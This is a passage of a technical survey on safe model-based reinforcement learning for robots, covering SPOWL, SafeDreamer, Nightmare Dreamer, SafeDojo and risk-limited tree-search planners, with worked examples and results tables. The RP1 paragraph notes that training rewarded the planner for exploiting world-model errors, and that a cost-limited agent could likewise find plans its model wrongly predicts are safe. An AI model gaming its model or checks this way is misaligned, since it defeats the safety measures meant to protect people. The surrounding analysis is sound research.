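The natural next step is to add a second critic for cost. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) did this in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*. Their agent, SPOWL, plans only 3 steps ahead and uses its two critics to estimate the reward and cost after that.

They first tried the constrained cross-entropy method with fixed limits, and found no setting that worked well. Without the cost critic, the planner detected danger too late. Even a limit of 1 unsafe step per 3-step plan allows about 70 unsafe steps in an episode of 200. Much lower limits kept the agent safe but greatly reduced its reward. With the cost critic, the agent hardly explored at the start of training. The policy was still unsafe, so the critic correctly predicted high costs and almost no plan met the limit. Higher limits let the agent explore but led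 to many more violations.

SPOWL replaces the fixed limit with one it recalculates at each step. Alongside the planner, it trains a safe policy with a form of Lagrange multiplier. At each step it samples some plans from this policy and calculates their average predicted reward and cost. It then keeps only those plans, from any source, that have at least the average reward and at most the average cost. If none qualify, it uses the policy's plans. After the search, the agent takes the chosen plan's first action only if the critics estimate that it is no worse than the policy's action on both reward and cost.

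Suppose the policy's plans average a reward of 10 and a cost of 2. SPOWL's planner accepts a plan with reward 12 and cost 1.5, and it correctly rejects one with reward 15 and cost 3. But it also rejects a plan with reward 8 and cost 0, because it can't trade reward for safety. Only the policy and its training can make that trade-off. The planner therefore won't brake for a hazard the policy has overlooked unless braking also increases the reward estimated by the critics.

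SPOWL still achieves strong results. Latyshev and colleagues compared it on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with TD-MPC2, which plans with a similar world model but ignores cost, and with several safe methods, including SafeDreamer, which also plans with a world model. Each cell gives the reward and then the cost per episode after 5 million training steps.

| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 (ignores cost) | SafeDreamer | PPO with multiplier (limit 25) |
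|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Point, goal 1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 14.5 / 19.7 |
| Point, goal 2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 2.0 / 33.7 |
| Point, push | 18.7 / 1.8 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 4.4 / 24.2 |
| Point, button | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 3.7 / 33.6 |
| Car, goal 1 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 18.4 / 30.5 |
| Doggo, goal 1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 |
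| Ant, goal 1 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 5.1 / 23.6 |

Doggo now walks safely and usefully, which none of Ray and colleagues' constrained algorithms achieved. Staying safe reduced reward only slightly in the simplest tasks, but by half in the second point task and by 70% in the button task. SafeDreamer had the lower cost in five of the seven tasks, but earned almost no reward in three of those. It could not collect data for the ant because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and the ant's can end sooner.

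SPOWL was much less safe during training than afterward. Its cost rates work out to roughly 50,000 to 140,000 unsafe training steps per task, and Latyshev and colleagues list early violations as a limitation.

They also tested the planner and the policy separately. In the pushing task, planning helped the robot avoid shoving the object into awkward places. With Doggo, the policy alone improved faster, and the planner alone caught up only near the end of training. In the full agent, over 60% of actions came from the planner.

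### When the search finds nothing

The argument for lookahead depends on the search finding a safe plan whenever one exists, which sampling doesn't guarantee. If every sampled plan is unsafe, that doesn't show whether no safe plan exists or the planner failed to sample one.

The car from the earlier example, travelling at 15 metres per second, can still stop when it is 19 metres from the pedestrian, but only by braking at almost full force on each of the next 25 steps. A planner that draws a random braking force for every step will practically never produce that plan. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, every plan in the batch that ends in a collision also has the same cost, so ranking them by cost can't guide the search. Adding "brake fully" to every batch solves the problem here, but in general the designer may not know which manoeuvre will be needed.

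Longer horizons make the problem worse. Suppose that at each step half the possible actions keep a plan safe. Then 1 random plan in 1,024 is safe over 10 steps, and about 1 in a billion over 30. A batch of 512 random plans has a 39% chance of including a safe one at 10 steps. At 30 steps, even 120,000 plans have only about a 1 in 9,000 chance. Real planners do better because they start from the previous plan and refine it over several rounds.

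Younger's planner uses the constraint to steer the search. It relies on *successive convex programming*, which replaces one hard problem with a series of easy ones:

1. Start from a complete plan and run it through the model.
2. Approximate the model, the reward and the safety constraint by straight lines around that plan. The simplified problem is convex, so a standard solver can find its best solution reliably.
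3. Solve it, with a charge for straying far from the starting plan, where the approximation is poor, and a heavy charge for breaking the safety constraint.
4. Run the new plan through the full model. If it achieves at least a quarter of the predicted improvement, adopt it. Otherwise, keep the old plan and double the charge for straying.
5. Repeat until the plan stops changing, or for at most 40 rounds.

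The safety constraint uses a network that estimates the distance to the nearest hazard. The planner subtracts a safety margin from this estimate and lets the robot use up at most 5% of what remains at each step. Younger also limited how sharply the networks' outputs can curve, so the error of the straight-line approximation grows at most with the square of the change to the plan.

If this planner converges to a plan that satisfies the constraint, the plan is safe according to the model, and no small change would improve it. If it converges to a plan that still breaks the constraint, no nearby plan is safe, provided the penalty for violations is high enough. These conclusions are stronger than sampling can support, but they compare the plan only with similar ones. A planner that starts with a route to the left of an obstacle may correctly find no safe route similar to it, even though there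 is a clear path to the right. The guarantees also apply only to the model, which may be wrong about the world.

The planner's safety depended heavily on its starting plan. When it started each search from its previous plan, 58% of episodes ended in a violation, compared with 21% when a small sampling run could supply the starting plan instead. Two pure samplers with the same computing time failed in 25% of episodes, and the combined planner's small advantage over them could be chance. That advantage disappeared across all six world models with a 10-step horizon. At longer horizons, the combined planner earned significantly more reward but converged less often, on 53% of steps with a 20-step horizon and 32% with a 30-step one.

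These results help explain why most of the failures in this experiment followed a plan that the model had already marked as unsafe. Younger also ran the samplers with 128 times as many plans, and they became no safer. In the simpler task, one sampler's failure rate went from 23% to 24% and the other's from 18% to 26%. If safe plans had existed but were hard to find, the larger samples should have found more of them. It is more likely that the robot was already too close to a hazard to avoid it, or that the learned distance estimate was ruling out safe plans. A poor search clearly does harm, as the 58% shows, but beyond a certain point improving the search stops helping.

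A wide safety margin can also prevent the search from finding a safe plan. In the simpler task, raising the margin from zero to half a metre cut violations from 57% to 7%. In the more cluttered task, violations fell from 37% to 13% at margins of 10 and 20 centimetres, then rose to 43% at half a metre. At that margin, the planner found no safe plan nearby on 26% of steps. It had no fallback, such as a stored plan for stopping safely, so it used the best unsafe plan it had.

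### The computing cost of search

Online planning repeats all this work at every decision. In Younger's tests, a small sampler ran six rounds of 512 plans, each 10 steps long. These 30,720 predicted steps per decision took 0.03 seconds on part of a graphics processor. The large sampler needed about 3.9 million predicted steps and 0.7 seconds. A car at 15 metres per second covers 10.5 metres in that time, more than half its braking distance. The successive convex planner was about as slow as the large sampler, so neither is fast enough for an agent that acts every tenth of a second.

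Planners can save time by searching less deeply and relying on critics, as SPOWL does with its 3-step plans. They can also learn how to search. Sommer and Schilling trained a neural network, RP1, to improve plans directly. RP1 runs one plan through the world model, uses a critic to estimate the value of the final state and how each action affects that value, and then adjusts the whole plan. It uses 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the cross-entropy planner. The saving in time is smaller because a graphics processor can run thousands of rollouts at once. RP1 was 13 times faster for a single planner and 67 times faster when 50 planners shared one processor.

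RP1 also produced better plans than the cross-entropy planner. In a task where a robot arm had to move a cube, RP1 succeeded in 92.7% of attempts and the cross-entropy planner in 80%, although an arm that did nothing would have scored 56%. But RP1 has no safety constraints, and the designer must retrain it for every new world model and horizon. Its training also rewarded it for exploiting the world model's mistakes. In some failed attempts, the arm missed the cube because the model had predicted that a grasp could lift the cube without touching it. Training the model further on these failures made such errors less common but did not eliminate them. An agent with a cost limit could learn to exploit its model in the same way, by finding plans that the model wrongly predicts are safe.

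## Training a policy on imagined futures

In background planning, the agent uses its rollouts during training to improve a policy, so it does not need to search at every decision. SMBPO, which calculates its penalty from the horizon, works this way and takes measurements of the robot's body as input. Many later agents start from camera images instead, which are much harder to predict.

### Predicting in a compressed state

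A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, most of which are irrelevant to the task. It also omits relevant information, such as the speed of an obstacle or a hazard that has just passed out of view. Dreamer, a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, handles both problems with a recurrent world model. The model describes each moment by a *latent state*, which combines a memory *h* of what has happened so far with a compact description *z* of the current image.

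$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim q(z\mid h_t,o_t),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(z\mid h_t).$$

The network f updates the memory from the previous latent state and action. The encoder q then compresses the new image o_t into z_t, while the predictor p computes ẑ_t, an estimate of z_t, from the memory alone. Training brings z_t and ẑ_t closer together. Once they are close enough, the model can generate rollouts without camera images by using ẑ_t in place of z_t. Researchers call such rollouts "imagined".

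A safe agent of this type trains in much the same cycle as SMBPO, but its world model also learns to reconstruct the stored images, rewards and costs from the latent state. The agent encodes stored images into latent states and starts its rollouts from them. It then trains one critic on the predicted rewards and another on the predicted costs, and adjusts the policy towards higher predicted reward and lower predicted cost.

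The rollouts consist entirely of latent states. The model doesn't have to draw the images, so the agent can generate many rollouts cheaply.

### SafeDreamer

SafeDreamer, published by Huang and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, uses the world model from the third version of Dreamer in three agents.

| Agent | How it picks an action | How it limits cost |
|---|---|---|
| OSRP | Online search | Rejects plans whose predicted cost is over the limit |
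| OSRP-Lag | Online search | Rejects the same plans, then ranks the rest by reward minus a price on long-term cost |
| BSRP-Lag | Trained policy, no search | Puts a price on predicted cost while training the policy |

All three agents predict 15 steps ahead. Each action lasts four simulator steps, so a rollout covers 60 of the 1,000 steps in an episode. OSRP and OSRP-Lag search with the constrained cross-entropy method. They try 500 plans in each of six rounds, which takes 45,000 predicted steps per decision.

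A cost limit for a whole episode says little about such a short plan, so the two searching agents extrapolate. They take the average predicted cost per step of the plan and multiply it by the length of the episode, L:

$$\hat C_{\text{episode}}=\frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,\hat c_t .$$

With a limit of 2 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a plan passes only if its predicted cost averages less than 0.002 per step. One certain contact in a 15-step plan extrapolates to a cost of about 67 over the episode, so in practice the limit rules out any plan in which the model clearly predicts a contact. But a plan that ends just before the robot reaches a hazard has a predicted cost of zero and passes, even if the robot is moving too fast to avoid the hazard.

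The cost critic is meant to cover what happens after the plan ends. OSRP-Lag and BSRP-Lag combine it with the predicted costs by working backwards from the last step of the rollout:

$$C_t=\hat c_t+\gamma\big[(1-w)\,V_c(s_{t+1})+w\,C_{t+1}\big],\qquad C_H=V_c(s_H).$$

V_c is the critic's estimate, and w, set at 0.95, determines how far the combined estimate relies on the rollout. Suppose the model predicts no contact in the next two steps. The critic's estimate is 1 for the state after those steps but only 0.2 for the state between them, because the critic has not yet learned where that state leads. Ignoring the discount, the combined estimate is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.96. The rollout has largely corrected the critic's low estimate, and training then moves the critic towards the corrected value.

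Huang and colleagues left the critic out of the test that rejects plans so that its errors would not affect that decision. In OSRP-Lag, the critic only influences the ranking of plans that have passed the test.

BSRP-Lag has no such test, so its safety depends on the price it puts on cost during training. It sets the price with an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a squared term to the usual penalty. If Δ is the estimated cost minus the limit, the penalty and the update are

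$$\Psi=\lambda\Delta+\frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^{2},\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\mu\Delta ,$$

as long as λ + μΔ is not negative. Otherwise the multiplier λ becomes zero and the penalty no longer depends on cost, so the policy trains on reward alone. The weight μ is at least 1 and grows very slowly.

Suppose the limit is 2, λ is 0.01, μ is 1 and the estimated cost is 5. The penalty is 0.03 + 4.5 = 4.53, and the multiplier rises to 3.01. The ordinary update with a step size of 0.01 would have raised it only to 0.04. Even before the multiplier changes, the squared term makes each further unit of cost add more to the penalty as the violation grows.

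Huang and colleagues made the limit even stricter by adding up the cost estimates from every step of the rollout. Each estimate already includes later costs, so one predicted contact can count several times. They found that this brought the policy closer to zero cost than averaging did.

### What SafeDreamer achieved

The main experiment covered five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images as input. Huang and colleagues trained each agent for 2 million steps and repeated every experiment five times. BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, with 94.3% lower cost. LAMBDA, a 2022 method, also trains a policy in a Dreamer model and uses pessimistic estimates of cost. In the simplest goal task and the pushing task, SafeDreamer matched the reward of the original DreamerV3, which ignores cost.

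This doesn't show how much of the improvement came from SafeDreamer's handling of cost. LAMBDA uses the first version of Dreamer, which Huang and colleagues describe as a handicap, so part of the difference may come from a better world model. Their other tests suggest that the model matters a great deal. When they stopped training it to reconstruct images, cost did not fall at all. A larger latent state reduced cost further, and giving unsafe steps more weight in training the cost predictor also seemed to help. Unsafe steps are rare in the data, so a predictor that treats all steps equally can be accurate overall and still miss many of them.

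Reconstruction may matter less when the input is simpler. SPOWL, the planner that must improve on a safe policy, reached low costs with a world model that never reconstructs its input. That input consists of measurements of the environment's state, which leave out most of the irrelevant detail in an image.

In a car-racing game where cost was the number of steps on which a wheel skidded, BSRP-Lag cut the average cost from 580 to 0.04, and its reward was less than 2% below DreamerV3's. In a driving simulator, it learned to wait for dense traffic to clear and reached its destination in all ten tests, while PPO with a penalty in the reward did so 72% of the time. The tests used the same stretch of road as training, and BSRP-Lag still averaged 2.2 steps per trip in a collision or off the road.

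SafeDreamer did less well in the later comparison with SPOWL, earning almost no reward in several tasks. Latyshev and colleagues argue that agents based on Dreamer have difficulty with large continuous spaces. A robot with many joints would have such a space.

### Online search compared with background training

The three SafeDreamer agents share a world model design, so they can be compared unusually directly. In the button task, where the obstacles move, the searching agent OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag. Huang and colleagues suggest this was because OSRP could use fresh predictions of where the obstacles were going. BSRP-Lag also trained on predicted obstacle movements, but it had to fit what it learned into one policy for every arrangement of obstacles, while a search only has to handle the current arrangement.

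In the pushing task, the result was reversed. The best technique is to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the middle of the box and push from there. BSRP-Lag learned to do this, while OSRP and OSRP-Lag rarely found it. A random plan is unlikely to contain the precise movements that line up the head with the gap. Background training can build up the technique through many small improvements, each of which stays in the policy. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that 15-step searches with a limited number of plans can't find such dexterous strategies in time. They did not test either explanation separately.

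They also ran a planner that used the simulator itself as its model, so its predictions were exact. It still struggled to stay safe in the button task. They attribute this to the lack of a cost critic, since a 15-step plan can avoid every contact and still leave the robot in the path of an obstacle that arrives on step 16. The planner also tried only 150 plans per round, against SafeDreamer's 500, because running the simulator took so much computation, so some of its failures may come from trying fewer plans.

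Outside safety, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either online or background planning. In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) found that classical forms of online planning did worse than background planning. Modern forms did as well or better, both when the agent was still learning its model and when it had to transfer to a new task. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names quick adaptation as a key advantage of online planning, provided the model is accurate.

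An online planner can also detect when every plan it has found is unsafe. A policy trained in the background outputs an action in any situation, including ones that its rollouts never covered, without any check on where that action leads.

### Nightmare Dreamer: a trained policy with one rollout as a check

*Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check with much less computation than a full search. It trains two policies in a Dreamer-style world model. The *control actor* maximises reward and ignores cost. The *safe actor* minimises predicted cost but also learns to imitate the control actor, so that it still makes progress. For the imitation, a separate network learns to tell the two actors' actions apart, and the safe actor scores better when its actions resemble the control actor's.

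Before each action, the agent runs the control actor forward in the world model and adds up the predicted costs. If the total is within a safety budget, the control actor chooses the action; otherwise, the safe actor does. This requires one rollout per decision, compared with SafeDreamer's 3,000.

Suppose a robot is heading for a boundary that it will cross in eight steps. With a 5-step rollout, the control actor keeps choosing actions for another three steps. With a 10-step rollout, the safe actor takes over immediately. Switching works only if the safe actor can still stop the robot in the remaining distance, and the agent never checks that, because it rolls out only the control actor. The decision to switch doesn't use the cost critic either, so a hazard beyond the end of the rollout doesn't affect the decision.

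Oseni and colleagues tested Nightmare Dreamer in Safety-Gymnasium's circle task, in which a robot earns reward by driving in a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a boundary. They reported results for the Point and Car robots at the easiest of three levels. Nightmare Dreamer used camera images and trained for 1 million steps, while the model-free methods it was compared with trained for 10 million. It stayed under the safety budget with nearly zero cost and overtook the other methods with as little as a twentieth of their experience.

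The evidence for the two-actor design is still limited. The efficiency gain could come from the world model alone, since Oseni and colleagues did not compare their agent with SafeDreamer or any other model-based method. They also did not test it on real robots, and they list both gaps as future work. Their published update rule lowers the Lagrange multiplier when cost exceeds the budget, which is the opposite of the usual rule but probably a misprint.

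### SafeDojo: training robot arms inside a video model

Background planning can also work without any new experience. In *VLM-SAFE* (2025), a Dreamer model learns from a fixed set of driving data that includes overhead images of the road, and the driving policy trains on the model's rollouts. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the idea to much larger networks and tests the result on real robots.

SafeDojo trains a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. This policy has 7 billion parameters. The world model is a video generator with 14 billion parameters, adapted to predict what the camera will show after a given series of movements. It predicts eight steps at a time, and each block of eight continues from the video predicted so far.

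Two smaller networks evaluate the rollout. One estimates from each predicted frame whether the task is complete. The other estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step of an eight-step block, using the latent state before the block and the planned movements. The cost of a rollout is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. If a 240-step rollout has a contact probability of 0.9 at 16 steps and zero at the others, its cost is 0.9, whereas an average over all steps would be 0.06.

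SafeDojo generates 16 rollouts from the same starting image and instruction, and compares them with one another instead of using a critic. For each rollout, it calculates how many standard deviations the reward and cost lie above the group's averages. It then multiplies the cost score by a Lagrange multiplier and subtracts the product from the reward score. If a rollout scores 1 on reward and 2 on cost, a multiplier of 0.2 gives 0.6, so training makes those movements more likely. Raising the multiplier to 0.6 changes the result to −0.2, so training makes them less likely.

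Without a critic, the rollouts have to be much longer than SafeDreamer's. They run for up to 240 steps on ordinary tasks and 512 on long ones, which gives prediction errors more time to build up. The video model's training occasionally includes frozen frames to prepare it for flawed input.

The simulated tests used SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 tasks in which a robot arm must move objects without touching an obstacle. *SafeDojo* compares its policy with several others that start from the same trained network. AEGIS adds a filter that corrects unsafe movements, SafeVLA trains directly in the simulator with a cost limit, and WMPO trains in a world model but ignores cost. "Safe success" means completing the task without a collision. The collision figures below are averages of the published results across the 16 tasks, and the last column comes from a separate test on real arms.

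| Policy | Task success | Safe success | Episodes with a collision | Safe success, real arms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 36.1% | 10% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 18.5% | 16% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 28.8% | 36% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 35.6% | 18% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 27.3% | 70% |

SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA in simulation comes mostly from completing more tasks, since the two collided almost equally often. The effect of the cost limit is clearer in the comparison with WMPO, which collided in 36% of episodes, compared with 27% for SafeDojo. When the obstacles were in positions the policies had not trained on, SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA in safe success shrank to 0.1 percentage points. If each task had 50 test episodes, as the published percentages suggest, that is one episode in 800.

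The results on real Franka arms were much stronger. Each policy attempted five tasks ten times, with a box in the arm's path. SafeDojo completed 38 of the 50 attempts, 35 of them without touching the box. WoVR, which also trains in a world model but has no cost limit, completed 33, only 11 of them safely. *SafeDojo* advises caution because ten attempts per task is a small sample. Still, the gap in safe completions is too large to dismiss as chance.

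Training did not require any real-world collisions. The video model and the contact predictor learned from simulated data, including 750 episodes with collisions for each group of four tasks, and the real arms contributed only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. SafeVLA trained one of its policies through 4,282 unsafe simulated episodes. A world model reduced the number of accidents needed for training, but the contact predictor still had to learn from collisions. The data recorded only whether contact occurred, so a light touch counted the same as a hard blow.

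The Lagrange multiplier did not remove the need to choose a penalty, because training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, too few for its starting value to stop mattering. On one task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Meeting the cost limit in rollouts also did not guarantee safety. The selected policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the limit of 0.2, but SafeDojo's policies still collided in more than a quarter of the simulated test episodes.

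## Planning within a limit on the probability of failure

Most of the planners described so far score a fixed sequence of actions by its predicted cost. This works poorly for a chance constraint when the environment is random, because the probability of failure depends on how the agent will respond to each possible outcome. A car that will brake if the lorry ahead brakes is safer than one that fixes its speed for the next ten steps. A planner that limits the probability of failure therefore needs branching plans, which are usually built with Monte Carlo tree search.

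### Monte Carlo tree search

The root of the tree is the current state. It has a branch for each action, and each action has a branch for each outcome the model considers possible. A node further down thus represents one possible history of actions and outcomes. The search grows the tree by repeating four phases:

1. *Selection.* Move down from the root, choosing an action at each node and drawing its outcome from the model, until the path reaches the edge of the tree.
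2. *Expansion.* Add one or more new nodes there.
3. *Simulation.* Estimate the reward that would follow from a new node, either by playing random actions to the end or by using a trained predictor.
4. *Backpropagation.* Carry the estimate back up the path, updating the average reward and the number of visits at every node.

When time runs out, the agent takes the best action at the root. It then searches again from the node that matches the real outcome, as in model predictive control.

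Selection has to divide its effort between actions that look good and actions it has hardly tried. The standard rule, UCT, picks the action with the highest value of

$$v_i+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where v_i is the action's average reward so far, n_i is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the node, and C sets the appetite for exploration. Suppose that one action averages 0.6 over 90 visits and another averages 0.5 over 10. With C = √2, they score 0.92 and 1.46, so the search tries the second one next.

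Averaging over outcomes can hide rare disasters, so *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) scores each complete outcome before averaging. A chance constraint, which limits the probability of failure, needs only one more number per node, the probability of failure from that node on. If an action fails immediately with probability p, and otherwise leads to a state from which the probability of failure is p′, its total risk is p + (1 − p)p′. For example, an immediate risk of 2% followed by a later risk of 5% gives a total risk of 6.9%.

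### When the best policy is random

A limit on risk also changes what the best policy looks like. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, give a small example with deliberately large risks. The limit on the probability of failure is 0.6, and the agent has two actions:

- Action *a* earns a reward of 1. It fails at once with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns the agent to the same state, where the predicted risk is 0.4. Its total risk is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.
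- Action *b* earns nothing and leads to a state with a predicted risk of 0.1.

An agent that must choose a single action can only take *b*, because the risk of *a* exceeds the limit. If the agent can instead take *a* with probability x and *b* otherwise, its risk is 0.7x + 0.1(1 − x), which stays within 0.6 as long as x is at most 5/6. The discount factor is 0.95 and the predicted future reward after surviving is 1, so *a* is worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 1.475. Taking *a* with probability 5/6 therefore earns 1.23 on average, while always taking *b* earns 0.

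### RAlph and its risk budget

Brázdil and colleagues built a planner called RAlph, whose name joins "risk" and AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining tree search with learned predictions. For each state, RAlph's predictor estimates future reward, the risk of failure, and how likely its policy is to choose each action. The search uses these estimates in place of random simulation. The search's selection rule uses reward and the predicted action probabilities, but not risk directly.

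Risk enters when the agent chooses its action. RAlph solves a linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are weighted sums, so that standard solvers can handle it quickly. The unknowns are the probabilities x_h of reaching each node h at the edge of the tree:

$$\max\sum_{h} x_h\big(R_h+\gamma^{\ell_h} v_h\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{h} x_h\,r_h\le\Delta .$$

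Here R_h is the reward collected on the way to h, ℓ_h is the number of steps to reach h, v_h and r_h are the predicted reward and risk from h onward, and Δ is the limit. Further constraints make the probabilities consistent. The agent chooses how to divide each node's probability among the actions, and the model's probabilities determine how each action's share is divided among the outcomes. In the example, the solution is to play *a* with probability 5/6.

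Δ is a budget, and the agent must update it after every step, because the outcomes that did not happen were also part of the original risk. To find what is left, RAlph has to subtract the risk assigned to the other outcomes and divide by the probability of the outcome that occurred. Suppose the agent played *a* and survived, which had a probability of 5/6 × 1/2 = 5/12. Immediate failure also had a probability of 5/12, and *b* had a probability of 1/6 with a risk of 0.1. The remaining budget is

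$$\frac{0.6-\tfrac{5}{12}\times 1-\tfrac{1}{6}\times 0.1}{5/12}=0.4 .$$

This equals the predicted risk of the agent's current state, as it should, since the plan used the whole limit. Brázdil and colleagues get 0.2 in their own illustration because they assume that the agent was certain to play *a*, in which case 0.5 + 0.5r must be at most 0.6. After a 5/6 mixture, a budget of 0.2 would be needlessly strict and bring the total risk to only 0.52. Their printed update rule also omits the weighting by probability. It is presumably shorthand, since taken literally it gives a budget of −1.25 here.

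A more serious weakness is that RAlph assumes the agent would have behaved as safely as possible in every outcome that did not occur. Suppose the limit is 10% and a step has two equally likely outcomes, after each of which the agent can choose any risk from 0 to 20%. Whichever outcome occurs, RAlph counts the risk from the other as zero and sets the budget to 0.1/0.5 = 20%. If the agent would take a 20% risk after either outcome, its overall risk is 20%, twice the limit. RAlph also raises the budget if no plan in the tree fits it, setting it to the lowest risk it can find.

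Brázdil and colleagues tested RAlph in mazes where a robot collects gold and each trap has a small chance of destroying it. They compared it with RAMCP, an earlier planner that also solves a linear program over a search tree but learns nothing between episodes. In a maze with 1,136 states and a 10% limit on the probability of losing the robot, RAMCP lost it in 65% of 1,000 episodes, or 41% with five times as much search, while RAlph lost it in 0.1%. RAlph stayed within the limit in every reported test, including one in a maze with about 6.5 million states, where RAMCP ran out of time.

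In that largest maze, raising the limit from 0 to 10% increased the average payoff by only 3%, from 1,270 to 1,311, and led to the loss of 62 robots per 1,000 episodes. With no limit, the payoff fell to 1,276, probably because the limit had also kept the search away from unpromising parts of the maze. In another maze, with the limit set to zero, the robot could slip into a trap if it approached the gold directly, so RAlph learned to drive it in circles until a random slip carried it past the danger.

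To handle problems of this size, Brázdil and colleagues relied on a learned predictor, which meant giving up the formal guarantee. Reported results for an earlier method with guarantees covered at most 752 states. RAlph's predictor was a table with an entry for each state, so these tests don't show how a neural network's errors would affect the risk of failure.

### One price or a whole curve

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) presents another approach, cost-constrained POMCP (CC-POMCP), a planner for problems in which the agent cannot observe the full state. It limits expected cost, which equals the probability of failure if a failure costs 1 and ends the episode. Each node stores an average cost as well as an average reward, and the search adjusts a Lagrange multiplier after every simulation.

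The small example shows why a single penalty on risk is awkward. With a penalty of λ per unit of risk, *a* is worth 1.475 − 0.7λ and *b* is worth −0.1λ. The search always chooses *a* when λ is below about 2.46 and always chooses *b* when λ is above it. The two are equally good only at exactly that value, so only there can the search have grounds for mixing them. Until λ settles there, the search gathers data with a policy that is either too risky or too cautious.

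Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, replaced the price with a curve. Each node in their planner, T-UCT, stores the best reward achievable at every level of cost, as a short list of corner points joined by straight lines. In the example the corners are (0.1, 0) for *b* and (0.7, 1.475) for *a*. The agent finds the corners just below and just above its limit and mixes the two actions so that the expected cost equals the limit:

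$$\text{probability of the riskier action}=\frac{\Delta-c_{\text{low}}}{c_{\text{high}}-c_{\text{low}}}=\frac{0.6-0.1}{0.7-0.1}=\frac{5}{6}.$$

If the draw selects *a*, T-UCT first sets the budget to 0.7, the cost of that corner. It then splits the budget between the outcomes. Immediate failure uses 0.5, and dividing the remaining 0.2 by the 0.5 probability of surviving gives a budget of 0.4 after survival. Unlike RAlph, T-UCT accounts for each alternative outcome using the cost the plan assigned to it, so the budgets cannot add up to more than the original limit if the estimates are right.

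Kurečka and colleagues also showed that CC-POMCP can break its limit even when a safe policy exists. In their counterexample, the limit on expected cost is 0.5, and an action leads with equal probability to a state where a cost of 1 is unavoidable or to one where the agent still has a choice. The unavoidable cost already uses the whole limit, so the agent should accept no further cost in the second state. CC-POMCP instead keeps the limit at 0.5 in both states, so the expected total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

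If some policy meets the limit, T-UCT can provably bring the expected cost as close to the limit as desired, given enough simulations per decision. The theorem assumes that the simulator matches the real environment, and it doesn't give the number of simulations needed.

The main test used a model of Manhattan with about 10²¹ states, in which a driver earns 1 for each repair job and incurs a cost of 0.1 for arriving late. With half a second per decision, T-UCT's average cost was within the limit in about three quarters of 600 configurations, and RAMCP's in a quarter. CC-POMCP stayed within it in 94%, but did so by refusing nearly every job, and it earned as little as a tenth of T-UCT's reward. In every configuration, a statistical test ruled out T-UCT exceeding the limit by more than 0.05. On small grids with fatal traps, where the limit was on the probability of failure rather than on average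 cost, T-UCT met it in 78% of configurations, RAMCP in 69% and CC-POMCP in 59%.

### Learning the risk before the search

Both planners estimate risk during the search, when time is short. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) moves that work to a training phase in a detailed simulator, where several neural networks learn to predict the expected future cost of each action. During the search, which can use a faster and cruder simulator, the planner adds this prediction to the cost already accumulated on the path and cuts off the branch if the sum exceeds the limit.

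In a task where a rover incurs a cost each time it uses its sensor, C-MCTS earned slightly more reward with 1,024 simulations per decision than CC-POMCP did with about a million. But C-MCTS discards a prediction when its networks' outputs differ too much, and then keeps the branch in its search, so it treats unfamiliar actions as safe. When Parthasarathy and colleagues required close agreement between the networks, the planner discarded most predictions that an action was unsafe and exceeded its cost limit.

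*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network on complete episodes to predict reward, good actions and the probability of later failure. It is designed for agents that are unsure of the true state, so each node of the search tree is a belief, which gives a probability for every state the agent might be in. The search averages the failure probabilities in the same way as rewards, and selects only among actions whose risk is within the limit.

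The search adjusts the limit at each node, raising it after reaching an action riskier than the current limit and lowering it slightly otherwise. With a target of 1%, the upward step is 99 times the downward one. The working limit is never below the target or the risk of the safest known action, so the agent always has an action to choose. Moss and colleagues tested the effect by removing one part at a time. The table gives the share of 100 test episodes that ended in failure.

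| Version | Finding a position with poor sensors (target 1%) | Avoiding an aircraft collision (target 1%) | Storing CO₂ underground without leaks (target 5%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full ConstrainedZero | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Fixed limit | 66% | 3% | 69% |
| Search without trained networks | 1% | 32% | 100% |
| Trained policy without search | 1% | 0% | 6% |

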